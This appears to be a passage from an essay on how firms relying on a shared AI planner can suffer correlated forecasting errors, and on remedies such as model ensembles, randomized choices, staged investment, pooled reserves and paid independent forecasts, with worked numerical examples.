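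Models that share no code can still fail together if they work from the same instructions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the anti-missile program from Knight and Leveson's experiment. The agents ran on models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the original 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

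Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. So an ensemble can be useful even when its members' errors correlate. But the task description deserves as much attention as the choice of models. If a vendor asks four models to forecast demand without saying whether to count the industry's own purchases for its new plants, all four may count them.

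### Training models to fail on different cases

A vendor with only one set of records may still want to give its customers different planners. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how a developer could train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They found that the answer depends on why the models fail.

Sometimes the records lack the relevant example. Suppose 1 past project in 100 used a type of transformer that takes twice as long to arrive. If a vendor has records of 100 randomly chosen projects, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them used it. In that case, every planner trained on those records would underestimate the wait, however many planners the vendor trained. The vendor would need about 460 records to bring this chance below 1 percent, and about 230 more for each further tenfold reduction. Cohen and colleagues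 proved that in some cases no training method can avoid this need for more data. They warn that running many models provides "false security" unless independent data support them.

In other cases the records are adequate, and a model fails because of random choices during training, such as the order in which it sees the examples. Training more models then helps if the training is replicable, meaning that the same random choices would usually lead to the same answer even with a different sample of records. Replicable training makes the models' answers depend mainly on the random choices, which the vendor can make separately for each model. If each model is usually right about a case, the chance that all of them get it wrong shrinks exponentially as the vendor adds models.

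Replicable training needs far more data than ordinary training, so unless the developer wants replicability for other reasons, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler method of splitting the records and training each model on its own part. If two planners trained on separate halves each get a given case wrong 10 percent of the time, both get it wrong only 1 percent of the time. But each planner learns from half as much data, so it is usually somewhat less accurate than one trained on everything.

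Splitting the records can't remove an error in a base model that all the planners share. Suppose a base model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. On a certain case, planners built on a sound model never fail, and planners built on a flawed one fail 20 percent of the time. Four planners would all fail about once in 10,000 times if their base models were trained separately, but eight times in 10,000 if they shared one.

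These results are mathematical, cover only yes-or-no judgments, and count only the cases that every model gets wrong. Counting those cases makes sense when one firm's good judgment is enough, for example to discover a supplier that the others have overlooked. It is less useful for total capacity, because an industry in which 17 of 20 motor makers overestimate demand will build almost as much excess capacity as one in which all 20 do.

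### Choosing partly at random

A vendor can also have its planner deliberately vary its recommendations, which helps when firms all crowd toward one option or all ignore another. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, proposed this for jobs, welfare benefits and medical treatment, which more people deserve than can receive. They would randomize only the cases that aren't clear. Suppose a planner ranks 40 suppliers and each firm wants ten on its approved list. Every firm would accept the top five and draw its other five at random from those ranked 6 to 15, with better odds for higher scores.

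In simulations with a lottery of this kind, the people selected were about 2 percent less suitable on average than those with the highest scores. But when more than two organizations were choosing, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20 percent. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records of unemployed people to simulate a program that helps the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. About 63 percent of those chosen strictly by score did stay unemployed that long, and the lottery lowered this figure by only 0.8 percent.

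A more careful lottery, which decided the cases where the model's predictions were uncertain, lowered accuracy even less. Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of a model on random halves of the data and accepted everyone whom all eleven selected. They then filled the remaining places by lottery, with odds that depended on how many versions had selected each person. With one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A lottery among people near the cutoff that filled as many places lowered it by 0.6 points.

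The paper's main argument concerns fairness. Jain and colleagues hold that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a job or a kidney should still have some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this and think fairness may require giving a scarce good to those with the strongest claims. Suppliers have no comparable claim to a motor maker's orders, so the case for a lottery in a buildout depends on what the firms learn from trying suppliers that the planner may have underrated. The firm that draws a poor supplier bears the cost of the trial, so the planner's vendor may have to compensate it.

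Adding randomness to each firm's plan does not correct an error in a shared estimate of a quantity. If twenty motor makers each overestimate their own sales by 10 units, they will build 200 units too many in total. If each plan also had an unrelated random error of about 5 units, the industry's typical error would still be about 201 units.

### Building in tranches

Firms that all accept the same wrong forecast can still limit the damage by spending the money in stages. Suppose the planner forecasts that customers will want 40 more units a year, but there is a 30 percent chance that they will want only 10 more. Each unit of new capacity costs $10 million. If the firms order all 40 units now and the forecast is wrong, they waste $300 million.

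They could instead order 20 units now, review the forecast after a year, and order the other 20 only if it still looks right. If the forecast is wrong and the review finds the error, the firms have built 10 units too many and waste $100 million. If the forecast is right, the last 20 units open a year late, which costs $30 million if each would have earned $1.5 million in that year. The second batch also costs 5 percent more, or $10 million, because it is ordered separately.

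| Plan | Cost if the forecast is right | Cost if it is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order all 40 units now | $0 | $300 million | $90 million |
| Two tranches, and the review always finds the error | $40 million | $100 million | $58 million |
| Two tranches, and the review finds the error half the time | $40 million | $205 million | About $90 million |

Tranches are cheaper whenever the chance of such an error is more than one in six, if the review is reliable. But if the review misses half the errors, waiting costs as much as it saves at the 30 percent chance in the example, so the benefit of waiting depends heavily on the quality of the review.

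A review can easily fail, because firms learn little from early sales while a product is sold out, and a planner that checks its forecast against the data behind it will probably confirm it. A better review uses information the planner didn't have, and the firms decide beforehand which figures would make them stop. For example, they might cancel the second tranche if orders from outside the industry have grown by less than 10 percent. Without such a rule, they may explain away bad news, as the American utilities seem to have done after 1973.

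When no useful evidence will arrive within a year, firms can split a project into stages by cost instead of quantity, paying first for designs, permits and deposits on delivery slots and putting off foundations and machinery for as long as possible. This keeps most of the schedule intact while they wait for better information. The utilities that deferred reactors in 1974 could do so cheaply only where they had built little.

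A firm that waits alone also risks losing delivery slots and customers to its rivals. The five stages have to pause together, because a stage that pauses alone will hold back the rest. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so the rule may have to come from someone who deals with each firm separately, such as a bank, which could release its loans in tranches and make each payment depend on the review.

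### How large a reserve has to be

Tranches mainly protect an industry from building too much, while a reserve (spare capacity or stock held to cover forecasting errors) protects it from building too little. The size of the reserve depends heavily on whether the firms make the same mistakes.

Suppose M firms draw on one reserve. Each firm's forecasting error has mean zero and standard deviation s, and the errors of any two firms have correlation r. The reserve has to cover the sum of the M errors. Their average has variance s²[r + (1 − r)/M], so their sum has variance M² times that, or M × s² × [1 + (M − 1)r]. The standard deviation of the sum is the square root of this variance.

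The firms then choose how often the reserve should be enough, which sets a multiplier, z. If errors follow a bell curve, a reserve of 1.645 standard deviations covers 95 percent of cases. This gives:

reserve = z × s × √(M[1 + (M − 1)r])

For twenty firms that each typically miss by 10 units, 95 percent cover requires:

| Correlation between firms' errors | Reserve | Reserve per firm |
|---|---|---|
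| 0 | 74 units | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 190 units | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 278 units | 13.9 |
| 1 | 329 units | 16.4 |

If each firm kept its own reserve, it would need 16.4 units, and the industry would need 329. When errors are independent, pooling saves 255 of those units, because one firm's shortage usually coincides with another's surplus. When all the firms share one error, they run short together and pooling saves nothing. The required pooled reserve equals 329 divided by the square root of the effective number of independent judgments, so making forecasts more independent reduces the reserve needed.

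A shared planner can make up for this by being more accurate, with the same break-even point as before. If the firms' own errors correlated at 0.3, the planner would have to cut the typical error by 42 percent for a reserve of 190 units to remain enough. The danger is that an industry adopts the planner and keeps its old reserve. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and each firm's accuracy stays the same, the 190 units run out in 13 percent of cases instead of 5. An industry that had assumed independent errors and kept only 74 units would then run short a third of the time.

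Raising the standard of cover also takes more units when errors are shared. Going from 95 to 99 percent takes 30 more units if errors are independent and 115 more if they correlate at 0.7. Whether the higher standard is worthwhile depends on how much a shortage costs. Cover of 95 percent makes sense if being one unit short costs 19 times as much as keeping one unneeded unit.

The formula leaves out shared bias. If the planner underestimates each of the twenty firms' needs by 5 units every year, the industry needs 100 units on top of the reserve. The formula also assumes that the correlation is the same in calm and turbulent years, although firms' errors tend to line up when demand changes direction. An industry should therefore estimate r from its worst years, if it has records of them. The spare capacity also has to be at the stage that runs short, since extra winding machines are no use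 without copper wire. When the planner has overestimated demand, the reserve only adds to the idle capacity.

### Paying for independent forecasts

Each of these safeguards works better if someone outside the planner also makes forecasts, because a review needs evidence from another source and an ensemble needs a member that makes different mistakes. An independent forecaster might survey customers, read electricity meters or count shipments, and should finish the forecast before seeing the planner's.

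Firms will probably pay for too few such forecasts. Suppose one costs $1 million a year and saves the industry $10 million a year on average by preventing overbuilding. If a hundred equal firms share the benefit, each gains $100,000, so none will buy the forecast alone. A firm that kept the forecast secret could improve its own plan, but it would save only on its own mistakes, and its rivals might guess the forecast from its orders.

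*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a similar problem, in which people in a group risk a common loss unless enough of them contribute to preventing it. Nobody knows how many contributors the group needs, but anyone can pay to find out. The information was worth buying only when it cost much less than contributing and could change the buyer's decision. A firm that will follow the planner anyway therefore has no reason to buy a second forecast.

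In the model, groups avoided the loss more often when people passed information along a network, although fewer of them paid for it. When buyers shared what they learned with their group and the risk was high enough, they did better on average than those who relied on others to buy. False information did the most harm when it came from the best-connected members of a network, and people who had bought their own information kept the false information from spreading. An industry may therefore need only a few independent forecasts if it publishes them widely. However, the model contains no real firms, and rivals may be less willing to share than its simulated people were.

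A good planner can make the shortage of independent forecasts worse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who add a little to general knowledge when they study their own situation. Accurate AI advice gives them less reason to study. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice on each person's situation remains good. Society then does best with AI advice of intermediate accuracy. This is a theoretical result, and few motor makers would choose a worse planner for the sake of general knowledge. A more practical implication of the model is that better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

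Payment can also encourage forecasters to use information that others overlook. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) models forecasters who predict a yes-or-no outcome that depends on up to 10,000 factors. Each forecaster watches one factor and, over time, imitates whoever earns the most. If every correct forecaster gets the same reward, nearly all of them end up watching the single most important factor. If correct forecasters split a fixed prize, much as in a betting market, they spread over only the top tenth of the factors. With 10,000 factors, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time under the split prize, compared with about 80 percent if the forecasters divide evenly among the factors.

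Mann and Helbing instead propose paying only forecasters who are right when most others are wrong. Forecasters then spread over all the factors in proportion to each factor's importance, and the majority is right nearly every time. The result assumes a very large number of forecasters and an outcome that everyone eventually learns.

The rule would be easy to exploit in practice, because a forecaster who earns nothing when the majority is right loses nothing by always predicting the opposite of the majority. The simulated forecasters couldn't do this, because they only reported what they saw. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) stresses that rewards must depend on accuracy, since people otherwise look for a unique opinion to state. It also found that a small amount of competition usually makes a group more accurate,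 though its members become slightly less accurate individually.

One way to keep errors from lining up is to pay independent forecasters for how much they improve on the planner's forecast, and charge them when they do worse. Suppose the planner forecasts demand of 125 units, a forecaster predicts 110, and customers want 100. The squared errors are 625 and 100, so the forecaster earns 525 points. If the planner had forecast 105 and the forecaster 80, the squared errors would be 25 and 400, and the forecaster would lose 375 points. Copying the planner earns nothing, and contradicting it without better information loses points on average. A forecaster does best by giving an honest estimate, and gains the most by finding something the planner missed.

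Such payments would be rare and irregular. If the planner makes a serious error once every ten years, a forecaster who catches half of these errors and whose work costs $1 million a year would need about $20 million per catch to break even. Few forecasters could wait that long, so most of the money would have to come as a regular fee, with a smaller bonus for accuracy.

A bank that lends to 30 of the 100 firms has a better reason to pay that fee than any single firm, because it would gain about $3 million a year from a forecast that costs $1 million. Insurers and large customers may be in the same position. The planner's vendor has the data and the customers, but it earns more when those customers expand. An industry association could charge all its members, but it would have to pay for new forecasts. The American utilities' association just combined its members' own. Governments already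 pay for public statistics and could publish forecasts too.

The funder of a buildout would probably do better to hire separate specialists to forecast copper, power and final demand than to hire one general forecaster. This inference comes from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which modeled systems that gather people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. Systems trained on a single topic or on nearby people reliably improved learning, while replacing them with one global system made people worse informed about at least one thing.
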